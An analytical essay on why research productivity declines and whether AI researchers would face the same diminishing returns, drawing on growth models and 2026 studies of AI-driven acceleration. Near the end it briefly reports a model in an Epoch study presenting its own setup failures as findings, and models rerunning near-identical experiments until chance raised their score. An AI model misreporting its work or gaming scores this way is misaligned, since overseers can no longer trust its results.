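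Growth between 1600 and 1750 may not have come mainly from ideas. Mokyr attributes most growth before 1750 to trade and to institutions that allocated resources better. Bouscasse and colleagues note that the enclosure of common land and Henry VIII's sale of monastic estates would both appear as productivity gains in their estimates. Such reforms raise measured A without any change in research, so an economist who counts them as ideas will overstate φ while the reforms are under way.

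### How research funding affects output today

Modern evidence on institutions mostly concerns δ. For *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025), Bertolotti, Myers and Tham asked professors at about 150 American universities and colleges how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would pay 10 cents for a dollar of funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration. Researchers who expect to produce more with extra money or time should be willing to pay more for it, so their answers can be used to infer how productive they think they are.

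Within a broad field, a researcher at the 90th percentile is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Within narrower fields, the ratio is about 29. More productive researchers get more money and time, but only loosely in proportion to their productivity. Bertolotti and colleagues calculate that reallocating the same resources could raise scientific output by about 160%.

They describe this as a plausible upper bound. The answers concern hypothetical choices, and researchers may misjudge their own ability. Errors in measuring productivity also make the misallocation look worse than it is. Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that the existing system would need only about 40% more funding to produce the same 160% gain in output. That is surprisingly little, which is another reason not to rely on the exact figures.

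Even at face value, better allocation would be a one-off gain. Suppose φ is −2.1, steady growth is 1.3% a year, and a reform made all research 2.6 times as effective. Growth would jump to 3.4%, then fall halfway back to 1.3% in about eight years. Technology would eventually be about 36% higher than otherwise, which would still be an enormous benefit.

The estimate also limits how much of the low American φ could come from worsening allocation. If research funding had been perfectly allocated in the 1930s and had since become as inefficient as Bertolotti and colleagues find, δ would have fallen by a factor of 2.6. Because TFP tripled over the same period, this would lower the measured φ by about 0.9, so a true φ of −1.2 would appear as −2.1. But the survey covers a single moment, and there is no evidence that allocation was close to perfect in the 1930s. The actual bias is probably much smaller,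 though a study of professors can't rule out larger losses in company research.

### Which effects could last

Most institutional improvements have a limit. The share of people doing research can't exceed 100%, funders can't do better than a perfect allocation, and a method for avoiding dead ends can save only the effort wasted on them. Mokyr argues similarly that gains in overall growth from better institutions run into diminishing returns. Patents, prizes, experimental testing and funding reform can therefore raise the measured exponent only temporarily, while they spread.

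An institution can permanently raise φ only if it becomes more valuable as knowledge accumulates. The best candidates are the exchange between science and instrument makers, and systems for publishing, indexing and checking discoveries, if those systems keep old knowledge accessible as the total grows. Institutions could also lower φ. Mokyr worries that they adapt slowly while technology changes ever faster, and φ would fall if each advance left research rules further out of date.

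The evidence that institutions affect δ and s is much stronger than the evidence that they affect φ. The data on French cities come closest to showing an advantage that widens as technology advances, but they mostly measure the spread of other people's inventions.

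## Whether the exponent depends on who does research and how it is organized

The people doing research have changed at least as much as the institutions around them. Before the eighteenth century, farmers, millers and metalworkers made most improvements in the course of other work. Professional engineers took over part of this work in Britain after 1760, and in the twentieth century firms moved much of it into laboratories staffed by teams of graduates. If a researcher in 2000 contributed a different amount from one in 1950, counting researchers mismeasures L, and that error distorts the estimate of φ.

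If q is researchers' average effectiveness, the true research input is q · L. Ignoring a change in q biases the estimate of φ in the same way as ignoring a drift in δ. If λ is 1, ignoring a yearly decline in q lowers the reported φ for modern America by about 0.7 for each percentage point of decline.

### Engineers in industrial Britain

Hanlon's *The Rise of the Engineer* (2022) linked British patents from 1700 to 1849 to 8,328 inventors and their stated occupations. Engineers hardly appear before 1760, but they account for about 10% of patents in 1800–1810, 20% by the 1840s and just under 30% by the 1860s. Contemporaries placed them between the scientist and the working mechanic, and design and invention were central to the job.

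Engineers produced more patents per decade than any other kind of inventor, and their patents were better by several measures, such as mentions in later publications. They also worked in more fields and had coinventors more often. Joseph Bramah first appeared in the records in 1778 as a cabinet maker. From 1795 he called himself an engineer, and his later patents included a beer engine, a planing machine, a device for numbering banknotes and a fountain pen.

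Hanlon finds that the same person became more productive after starting to use the title "engineer", which suggests that inventors were not simply adopting a fashionable label. But a run of successful inventions could have persuaded someone to take up engineering full time. Engineers in France were also more productive than other inventors there, but their numbers did not take off between 1791 and 1843, and many of them were British. So the shift toward engineers was largely British, at least until the middle of the nineteenth century.

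The engineering profession's effect was probably too small to explain the acceleration in growth by itself. If engineers held 20% of patents in the 1840s, and nobody else would have made any of those inventions, the profession raised the number of patents by 25%. The same reasoning gives 43% for the 1860s. Philippon's break around 1830 requires δ to rise by about 70%, even after allowing for population growth. Engineers could have had a larger effect if their patents were worth much more than average or their machines helped other people invent. However, Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, stress the craftsmen who adapted and improved new technologies, and patent counts miss much of that work.

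Hanlon also offers a model in which specialization makes inventors more productive and moves the economy from slow to fast growth. The model builds on Romer's, so a single gain in research effectiveness, δ, can permanently raise the growth rate. With φ at −1, a 43% rise in δ would eventually make technology only 20% more advanced than it would otherwise have been. The rise of the engineer is good evidence of a change in δ, but nobody has measured whether the advantage of professional inventors kept growing with technology, as a change in φ would require.

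### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth models) described how progress itself could make researchers less effective. People are born knowing nothing, so as knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before they reach the frontier. They can train for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or learn a narrower field. But many problems cross fields, so specialists have to work in teams, and a project that once occupied one person now occupies several.

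Trends in age, specialization and team size fit this account. Benjamin Jones found that Nobel laureates and great inventors began producing major work about eight years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its start. He also found that inventors had become more specialized. Jones, Stefan Wuchty and Brian Uzzi reported that the average American patent had 1.7 inventors in 1975 and 2.3 in 2000, and that the average science and engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000.

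Longer training explains little of the decline in research productivity. If a career that ends at 65 starts at 31 instead of 23, it is 19% shorter. Spread over a century, that is a loss of 0.2% a year, which would lower φ by about 0.1. The effect on modern estimates is smaller, because they mostly leave students out of L. A late start then lowers output per working researcher only if the lost years would have been unusually good. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that the quality of a scientist's research falls steadily over the career. A late start loses the best years if quality falls because of age, but only postpones them if it falls because of time spent in the field.

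Larger teams could matter much more. Inventors per patent grew 1.2% a year between 1975 and 2000. If each patent represented the same advance as before, output per inventor fell at that rate, which would lower φ by 0.8. That figure is an upper limit, because larger teams may produce better ideas.

Team size is also an imperfect sign of the burden. Hanlon's engineers collaborated more than other inventors but worked in a wider range of fields, so people can form teams because teams work well rather than because each member knows too little. Chen, Qiao and Zhang (2026), in *Over a Century of Economics Research Collaboration*, found that the mix of junior and senior economists in research teams has stayed stable. This is weak evidence against the idea that newcomers find it increasingly hard to contribute, though the theory is mainly about how much each person can cover.

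The burden differs from most of the organizational changes in this history because it grows with technology. If q falls in proportion to A^(−b), the measured exponent includes this effect, as it does for institutions that change alongside technology, and equals φ₀ − λb. Here φ₀ describes how hard ideas would be to find if learning took no time or effort. With λ = 1 and b at its upper limit of 0.8, a measured φ of −2.1 corresponds to a φ₀ of −1.3. Measured returns can therefore fall even if good ideas have not become scarcer.

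The burden of knowledge depends on people as well as ideas, because human memory, teaching and lifespan affect how long it takes to learn what is already known and how much of a career that takes up. If people did research until 85, the eight-year delay would take 13% of a career instead of 19%. People can also avoid learning some of what is known, since a good textbook can replace many old papers and a programmer can use a chip without knowing how to make one. For human researchers, the burden belongs in φ, but this makes φ depend partly on traits of our species. A researcher that could copy existing knowledge, as an AI system might, would face a different exponent.

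There is no particular reason for b to be constant either. If training time kept rising while working lives stayed the same length, the share of a career left for research would eventually shrink towards zero, and φ would become more and more negative.

### Falling ability as research expands

A growing research workforce may also draw in people who are less suited to the work. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate how much this happened in the United States. By their count, the number of researchers grew about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and researchers' share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. Over the same period, the share of workers with a college degree rose from about 10% to 37%.

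Nobody has measured researchers' ability directly over that whole period, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. In their model, people differ in how much they gain from college, how good they are at research and how good they are at other graduate jobs, and each person chooses the path with the best combination of pay and other rewards. If the people who join a group as it grows are less able than its existing members, the spread of earnings within the group should widen. It did widen, both for researchers and for other graduates.

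The second kind of evidence comes from people who changed jobs between 2010 and 2015. Before moving, those who left research earned about 8% less than researchers who stayed, and those who entered research earned almost 20% more than graduates who stayed in other jobs. The people closest to switching were therefore below average among researchers but above average among graduates in other jobs.

The fitted model implies that average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, nearly all of it because college expanded. A smaller share of graduates went into research, which slightly raised the average. In a 2026 update, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the fall was 53% between 1960 and 2021.

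Dividing research spending by graduate wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, doesn't correct for a decline in graduates' ability, because weaker graduates also pull down the average wage. Spending should instead be divided by the wage per unit of ability, which economists can't observe without knowing how able people are.

With researcher numbers growing 2.6% a year and TFP 1.5%, Ekerdt and Wu get a φ of −0.72 before the correction and 0.07 after it. A 49% fall over 57 years is about 1.2% a year when compounded. Their text gives 0.86%, which is the total divided by the number of years, but the φ of 0.07 requires the compounded rate. The correction removes a little under half of the decline they start with. The 2.6% figure is uncertain, since a sixfold increase in researchers over 57 years is 3.1% a year. At that rate, φ would be −1.1 before the correction and −0.3 after it.

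Bloom and colleagues start from a much lower φ, −2.1, because their measure of research grew 4.3% a year. Subtracting 1.2 percentage points from that growth raises φ to about −1.3. They got a similar result when they subtracted one point as a rough correction for the falling ability of graduates.

The weakest assumption is that selection caused the whole increase in the spread of graduates' earnings. Earnings also became more unequal among workers without degrees, so some of the increase probably had other causes, and the estimated fall in ability may be too large. Ekerdt and Wu reply that their model matches outside evidence. The model implies that the college wage premium would have been about 32% higher if graduates' ability had not fallen, compared with about 30% in an independent study.

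Ekerdt and Wu's 2026 appendix adds evidence that does not depend on earnings. In surveys of young Americans that began in 1979 and 1997, scientists and engineers in the later survey had lower test scores than those in the earlier one, while other workers' scores showed no similar decline. After adjusting for patent year, inventors who first patented in the 2010s also received about 43% fewer citations than those who first patented in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu accept that the patent result could partly reflect a growing burden of knowledge. Some decline in average ability seems likely, but the 49% is a model's estimate and could be far off.

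This loss depends on the *share* of people doing research, so it stops when that share stops rising, even if the number of researchers keeps growing with population. Crowding, represented by a λ below 1, depends on the number of researchers and never goes away. With 1% population growth, correcting for ability raises the long-run growth rate in Jones's 1995 model from 0.58% to 1.08% a year.

### A worked example of the effect on r

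Suppose the number of researchers rises tenfold, their average ability halves, and technology rises by a factor of 2.1. Effective research input therefore rises only fivefold. If growth is steady, r is the logarithm of the rise in technology divided by the logarithm of the rise in input.

| Measure of input | Rise in input | r | φ if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 10-fold | ln 2.1 / ln 10 = 0.32 | −2.1 |
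| Headcount adjusted for ability | 5-fold | ln 2.1 / ln 5 = 0.46 | −1.2 |

The correction multiplies r by ln 10/ln 5, or 1.43, regardless of how much technology has risen. Even if ability halved, φ would still be clearly below zero, because a fivefold rise in effective input is large.

An exponent of 0.46 is better for forecasts in which research grows because the population does, since researchers' average ability should hold steady. If a country instead recruits a much larger share of its people into research, average ability may keep falling, and 0.32 would be closer to the return it gets from adding researchers.

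### Research equipment

Researchers also need laboratories, instruments and computers. Erdil and colleagues list better equipment among the influences that counting researchers can leave out. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, add a stock of research capital to the equation and fit it to American data from 1968 to 2019, using patent applications to measure output.

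They estimate an elasticity of substitution between capital and researchers of 0.7 to 0.8. If the elasticity were 1, enough of one input could always make up for a shortage of the other, but below 1 the scarcer input limits how much can be produced. With an elasticity of 0.75 and equal weights on the two inputs, ten times as many researchers using the same equipment would produce only about 2.5 times as much, and adding more researchers could never raise output more than eightfold.

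Growiec and colleagues find that research productivity fluctuated around a constant level once they counted capital as a research input. They conclude that ideas have not become harder to find but need more sophisticated equipment, which has been scarce. If a shortage of equipment limited what researchers could produce, headcount overstates the growth in effective research input, and the true φ is higher than the usual estimate.

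Their raw figures point the other way. Research capital grew 3.4% a year and the number of researchers 2.1%, so including capital makes total input grow *faster*. With equal weights, input growth rises to about 2.7%. Since patent applications grew 3.2% a year and the stock of patents in force 2.4%, a simple calculation with λ = 1 and a constant δ gives

- (3.2 − 2.1)/2.4 ≈ 0.5 for φ when researchers are the only input
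- (3.2 − 2.7)/2.4 ≈ 0.2 for φ when capital is included

Both values use patents as the measure of output. If output is measured by TFP growth of 1.5% instead, φ falls from −0.4 to about −0.8. The finding that productivity did not fall therefore depends heavily on measuring output in patents, since applications per researcher were rising 1.1% a year even without counting capital as an input. Growiec and colleagues report that adjusted TFP and breakthrough patents largely confirm their results, but their fuller model lets the effectiveness of each input change over time, and the case for scarcity depends on those estimated changes.

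The measure of capital is also rough. It adds up past investment in research and development from the national accounts, and that investment includes researchers' salaries as well as machines. Some of what the model counts as equipment may therefore be knowledge that earlier researchers produced, which belongs in A.

Bloom and colleagues deflate research spending by wages, which understates how much equipment the money buys when instruments become cheaper relative to people. In Growiec and colleagues' data, spending divided by wages grew 2.4% or 2.5% a year, so counting capital separately adds about 0.3 percentage points to that growth rate and lowers φ by about 0.2. Measuring research in goods instead of people also lowers φ.

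### Talent once kept out of research

In 1960 about 10% of white male graduates in the American labour force worked in research, compared with under 3% of white female graduates. By 2021 the shares were about 7% for the men and 3% for the women. Many women and Black Americans never earned a degree. The organized laboratories that replaced independent inventors in the early twentieth century had also largely shut out women and immigrants.

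Removing barriers should raise researchers' average ability, because employers can fill the same number of jobs from a larger pool. Suppose research ability follows a power law with an exponent of 3 and employers always hire the most able people available. Doubling the pool then raises the average ability of those hired by 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). If this happened over sixty years, effective research input grew 0.4 percentage points a year faster than headcount, and correcting for it would lower φ by about 0.3. This overstates the effect for the United States, because the barriers did not vanish and the pool did not fully double.

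Ekerdt and Wu tested the extreme alternative assumption that all differences between groups reflect ability rather than barriers. Under this assumption, accounting for gender and race hardly changed the overall decline, which was 53%. Accounting for immigration reduced the decline since 1970 from 38% to 32%. They reject the assumption because it implies that the average immigrant's research ability is at the 95th percentile of people born in the United States.

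Opening research to previously excluded groups probably kept the average ability of researchers from falling further, but that gain can happen only once. A society that has just opened research to everyone may grow well for decades, and that growth would be a poor measure of how hard ideas are to find.

### What is left for the ideas to explain

The table applies each correction to Bloom and colleagues' estimate, with λ = 1 and TFP growth of 1.5% a year. The team figure assumes that inventors after the first on a patent add nothing, and the talent figure comes from the hypothetical example above.

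| Correction | Change in yearly growth of effective input | φ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2.1 | 0.32 |
| Falling average ability | −1.2 points | −1.3 | 0.43 |
| Larger teams | −1.2 points | −1.3 | 0.43 |
| Research equipment | +0.3 points | −2.3 | 0.30 |
| Talent once excluded | +0.4 points | −2.4 | 0.30 |
| All four | −1.7 points | −1.0 | 0.51 |

Falling ability accounts for about a quarter of the measured decline in research productivity, and larger teams for at most another quarter. Adjusting for equipment and newly admitted talent makes the remaining decline steeper. Adjusting for all four factors removes a little over a third of the measured decline. The true reduction may be smaller, because an inventor's lower output could be counted twice, once as lower ability and once as an effect of working in a larger team.

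A φ of −1.0 happens to be close to the rough estimate of −1.1 from population growth between 4000 BC and 1500. The choice of data matters more than any single correction. Ekerdt and Wu's headcount grows only 2.6% a year and leaves out equipment. With that headcount, the same four adjustments, including a larger one for equipment, would bring φ to about 0.2. Both −1.0 and 0.2 are below 1, so each further percentage gain would take more research than the last, even if researchers were as able as ever and had nothing more to learn.

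## Whether the exponent would carry over to AI researchers

AI systems doing research would face the same undiscovered ideas as people, but they would not need decades of schooling or retire at 65. The human record is therefore a guide to their exponent, φ, only to the extent that φ depends on the ideas themselves rather than on who is researching them. The table sorts the main causes of declining returns by whether they depend on the researchers being human.

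| Cause of declining returns | Effect on human research | With AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing out | Lowers φ | Remains, because the same discoveries are left to make |
| Long training | Lowers φ | Mostly disappears, because developers can copy a trained model |
| Falling ability of recruits | Lowers the measured φ | Disappears, because the last copy is as able as the first |
| Duplicated effort | Lowers λ | Could improve or get worse |
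| Slow or costly experiments | Limits research input | Remains, and may become the main limit |

Falling ability and the burden of knowledge each lower the American estimate of φ by at most about 0.8. Without either, φ would be about −0.5 instead of −2.1, and each doubling of technology would still require 2.8 times as much research to keep the same percentage growth.

Developers have to train each new AI model, and a larger body of knowledge takes more computing power to learn. But once they have trained a model, they can copy it any number of times without training each copy, while every human student has to learn the material from scratch.

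The need for experiments would be harder for AI researchers to avoid. Erdil and colleagues warn that a count of researchers in a software field can miss growth in the computing power used for experiments, which also drives progress. Experiments also take time. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) cites outside estimates that the largest AI training runs last three to four months. A laboratory that has to wait for one such run before planning the next can complete only three or four a year, however many researchers it has.

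### Many copies of one model

Human researchers duplicate each other's work partly because they don't know what others are doing. AI researchers could share results immediately, and a coordinator could give each copy a different question. That would raise λ towards 1.

But copies of one model may also produce the same ideas. Suppose a model can generate 1,000 promising projects and each copy picks one at random. A hundred copies would try about 95 different projects, a thousand would try about 632, and ten thousand would try nearly all of them, so further copies would add almost nothing. The λ measured locally falls from 0.95 with a hundred copies to 0.58 with a thousand and to almost zero with ten thousand. A coordinator could prevent the overlap, but the copies would still be limited to the 1,000 projects the model can generate.

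*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier 2026) describes a twelve-week trial in which 936 AI agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another and exchanged about 9,500 messages. About two thirds of the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas. This fits the worry that agents think alike, though it could also mean that each agent was unoriginal by itself. The project grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35, so counting the distinct findings per agent at each stage would give some evidence about λ.

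### Whether AI search raises φ

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl make the case for a higher φ in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*. In their model, a researcher can reach only A^a of the existing stock of ideas, where a is at most 1, and makes new ideas by combining the ones within reach. There are 2^(A^a) possible combinations. If the flow of new ideas rises with the logarithm of that number, then

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · ln(2^(A^a)) = (δ · ln 2) · L^λ · A^a

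so φ equals a. An AI system that searches the literature lets researchers reach more of it, which can raise a and therefore φ. Agrawal and his co-authors also consider AI that predicts which combinations are worth testing. With good enough prediction, the flow of ideas eventually outgrows any power of A, and no constant φ describes it.

But better search may raise only δ. A tool that doubles the number of ideas people can reach at every level of technology would, like a bigger library, leave a and therefore φ unchanged. A system that reads everything would raise φ to 1, because its advantage over people working alone would grow as ideas accumulate. If a is 0.5 for those people, they can reach 10 ideas when 100 exist and 100 when 10,000 exist, so the system's advantage grows from tenfold to a hundredfold.

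Language models train on a large share of all published text, so they may be closer to the system that reads everything. But nobody can reach more than all existing knowledge, so wider access can't raise φ any further once a is 1. The model also omits fishing out, so its φ can't be negative. If human researchers reach A^0.5 of existing knowledge, the flow of ideas is proportional to what they reach, and fishing out lowers φ to −2.1, then complete access would raise φ only to −1.6.

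AI can also speed up research by adding researchers, even if it doesn't improve search. This increase in L is the channel that matters most in recent models of automated research.

### Automation with fixed exponents

In May 2026, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek described how automation can offset diminishing returns while every exponent stays fixed. A version with a single field shows how. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, K the amount of computing hardware and H the number of human researchers. Twice as much hardware, or software that is twice as efficient, runs twice as many AI researchers, so their number is proportional to K · A. If AI does a share f of research tasks, the research input is

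L = (K · A)^f · H^(1−f)

Putting this into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = δ · K^(λf) · H^(λ(1−f)) · A^(φ+λf)

The exponent on A is now φ + λf. An economist who counts people and chips but overlooks the better software running on the chips will report that φ has risen, although neither φ nor λ has changed.

| Share of research automated | Exponent on A if φ = 0.5 | Exponent on A if φ = −2.1 |
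|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −2.1 |
| Half | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| All | 1.5 | −1.1 |

The table sets λ to 1. Growth accelerates even with fixed numbers of people and chips when the exponent on A exceeds 1, which happens when f · r is above 1. If research is fully automated, one of the two values of φ from the start of the puzzle, 0.5, meets this condition, because better software adds AI researchers faster than ideas get harder to find. The other value, −2.1, does not, because ideas get harder to find much faster than software adds researchers.

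Progress in several fields can also combine. If AI does the research on both software and chips, and gains in either one add to the number of AI researchers, the condition for acceleration becomes

f · (r_software + r_chips) > 1

Two fields with an r of 0.6 could meet this condition together at full automation, though neither could alone.

These formulas assume that more AI can always make up for a shortage of people. If some tasks are hard to automate, or if experiments need hardware that AI researchers would otherwise run on, extra AI researchers add much less. An elasticity of substitution below 1, like the one Growiec and colleagues estimated for research capital, would then cap the gain from automating the other tasks.

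### Estimates of r for software

Erdil and colleagues used the chess program Stockfish as a test case because detailed records of its progress exist. They measured efficiency by how much less computing power a newer version needs to play as well as an older one, and estimated r at about 0.8. Their other software cases mostly gave higher values with wider margins of error. They also report that in many fields no available measure of research input predicts progress significantly better than assuming λ = 0, so even the claim that measured research effort matters often rests on prior belief.

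*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of how fast AI efficiency has grown. The research group Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency grew about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold.

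In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

Calculating r from these figures also requires the growth rate of research input. The next table shows the r that each figure would imply at two assumed rates, with input doubling or quadrupling every year.

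| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | r if input doubles yearly | r if input quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Epoch AI | 2.8-fold | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 2.0 | 1.0 |

With λ = 1, these values of r correspond to a φ between −1.2 and 0.5. All the values of r are above the American aggregate of 0.32, but the comparison isn't fair, because doubling training efficiency doesn't necessarily double anyone's output. The more useful result is that plausible choices put r on either side of 1.

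Davidson (2026) also points out, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. If a company finds such an improvement and then trains a much larger model with it, part of the measured efficiency gain comes from the extra computing power. Estimates of r that include this gain are too high for a period when computing power is roughly fixed.

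In Davidson's invented example, a company trains its 2026 model with three times as much computing power as its 2025 model. It calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 3.3 times as much computing power as the 2026 model used to match the result. When it tests the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, the gain is only 2.5 times. Davidson thinks this bias is probably small in practice, because companies measure their progress every few months and computing power changes little in between. With these numbers, though, correcting for it lowers r by about a quarter. That would take an estimate of 1.2 down to 0.9, which is enough to change the answer to whether full automation would make growth accelerate.

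The same effect may help explain why Patel and Han's estimate is the lowest, since their largest training runs were tiny by commercial standards.

### Why a young field's r may not last

Modern AI research is a young field, and the measured r of young fields depends heavily on which researchers one counts. Suppose a speciality grows from 10 researchers to 1,000 while the wider discipline around it grows from 100,000 to 200,000, and efficiency in the speciality rises tenfold. Then r is 0.5 if one counts only the specialists and 3.3 if one counts the whole discipline. The right figure depends on how many of the speciality's ideas came from outside it.

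Fields also tend to borrow ideas early, and they can import each method only once. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers adopted neural networks that people had spent decades developing for other purposes. Stockfish's research input didn't include that earlier work, so the jump looked like a very high return on a small effort.

Patel and Han's results suggest a similar concern for language models. If data contributed three times as much to the gain as models did, much of the gain may reflect people learning to filter the public web. Future gains may have to come from making new data, which could be easier or harder than filtering.

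Efficiency also has a physical limit, because training a model must take at least some computation. As a field nears its limit, φ falls towards minus infinity. Nobody knows how far AI is from its limit, so a φ estimated from the past ten years could hold for another million-fold improvement or stop holding after a hundredfold one.

Research input also tends to grow fast in a young field. This can keep the field far from steady growth and make the simple ratio of growth rates misleading, as it was for the chess program.

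### The acceleration in 2026

Progress in AI sped up in 2026, while AI systems were taking over more of AI developers' work. Some of the best data come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training.

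*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the published figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Loss is not the same as A. In the usual scaling laws, loss falls towards a floor E as effective computing power C rises:

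loss = E + c · C^(−m)

C is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and c and m are constants. Each further fall of 0.01 in loss requires a larger percentage rise in C than the one before. If loss falls seven times as fast, C must therefore grow more than seven times as fast. But C depends on the size of the training run as well as the ideas behind it, so the figures can't be used to work out how much faster the ideas came.

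gw offers an explanation that needs little help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If nine months of the faster decline also reflect work from the two years before, the average fall over the whole period is about 0.06 a year. That is less than three times the earlier pace. gw's account is not established, but it fits the timing well, and any explanation based on AI researchers needs to do better than it.

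There are also doubts about the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss depends on how a model splits text into pieces, that OpenAI changed this method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the test used a small sample of OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. The post doubts this, citing the large gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 after almost three years of little change.

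Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes models useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) found that among publicly available reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier. An estimate of φ based on loss alone would count research on reinforcement learning as input without counting its results.

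### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the cause more directly. Lorica (2026) summarizes its results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

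The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes another cause. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's speedup may therefore be the same one-off gain, arriving later.

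Epoch AI found a related pattern across the industry, with three of four capability measures speeding up around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, did not speed up. This suggests that a new training method can accelerate progress on the tasks it targets without accelerating it everywhere. In the idea production function, such a method looks like a new field with easy early gains. The pattern makes nostalgebraist's explanation plausible, though METR had access to internal evidence that might count against it.

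### What AI researchers have found by themselves

Studies in which AI systems do whole projects show their abilities more directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents could measure their progress on public benchmarks. Their best methods reduced the failures and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers, and agents that started from those ideas did no better than agents without them.

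Other tests had less favourable results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time. After excluding gains that came from slower training or repeated runs, the better model achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Newer models that seemed to have memorized the paper still didn't match its result, so models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

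Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work. In Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), a model gave the systems it was studying too little room to answer in 22% of runs, then presented the failures as a finding about those systems' abilities. A November follow-up, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), found that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

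These results can be reconciled, because the agents that reduced bad behaviour had a score to improve and could try many things quickly, while Epoch's tasks required judgement about what was worth trying. In mathematics, where a proof can be checked immediately, there has already been what Pachocki calls an avalanche of AI advances. So δ for AI researchers probably varies a great deal between fields and is highest where results are easy to check.

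In the search models, a researcher who tests variations on known methods draws from a part of the distribution that others have already searched, and one who stops at the first attempt draws less often. Both habits make research less productive by lowering δ, but the next generation of AI models may not have them. They would lower φ only if they reduced productivity more as technology advanced, and no study has tested AI researchers at different levels of technology.

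### What a sevenfold speed-up implies

Suppose that progress in A, and not only in loss, became seven times as fast. At a given level of technology, the growth rate is proportional to δ · L^λ, so if δ is fixed, the increase in research input needed for this speedup depends only on λ.

| λ | Increase in effective research input for a sevenfold speed-up |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7-fold |
| 0.75 | 13-fold |
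| 0.5 | 49-fold |

φ is the same in every row and could have any value. A sevenfold rise in δ would produce the same speed-up with no extra input. A sudden acceleration is therefore evidence about research input and δ, just as Philippon's break in British growth around 1830 was.

Data on input could in principle identify λ, but the present figures are much too rough. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, argues from an eightfold rise in the code each Anthropic contributor merges that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. If AI exactly doubled effective input and caused the entire speed-up, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for that speed-up would put λ anywhere from 0.14 to 1.5.

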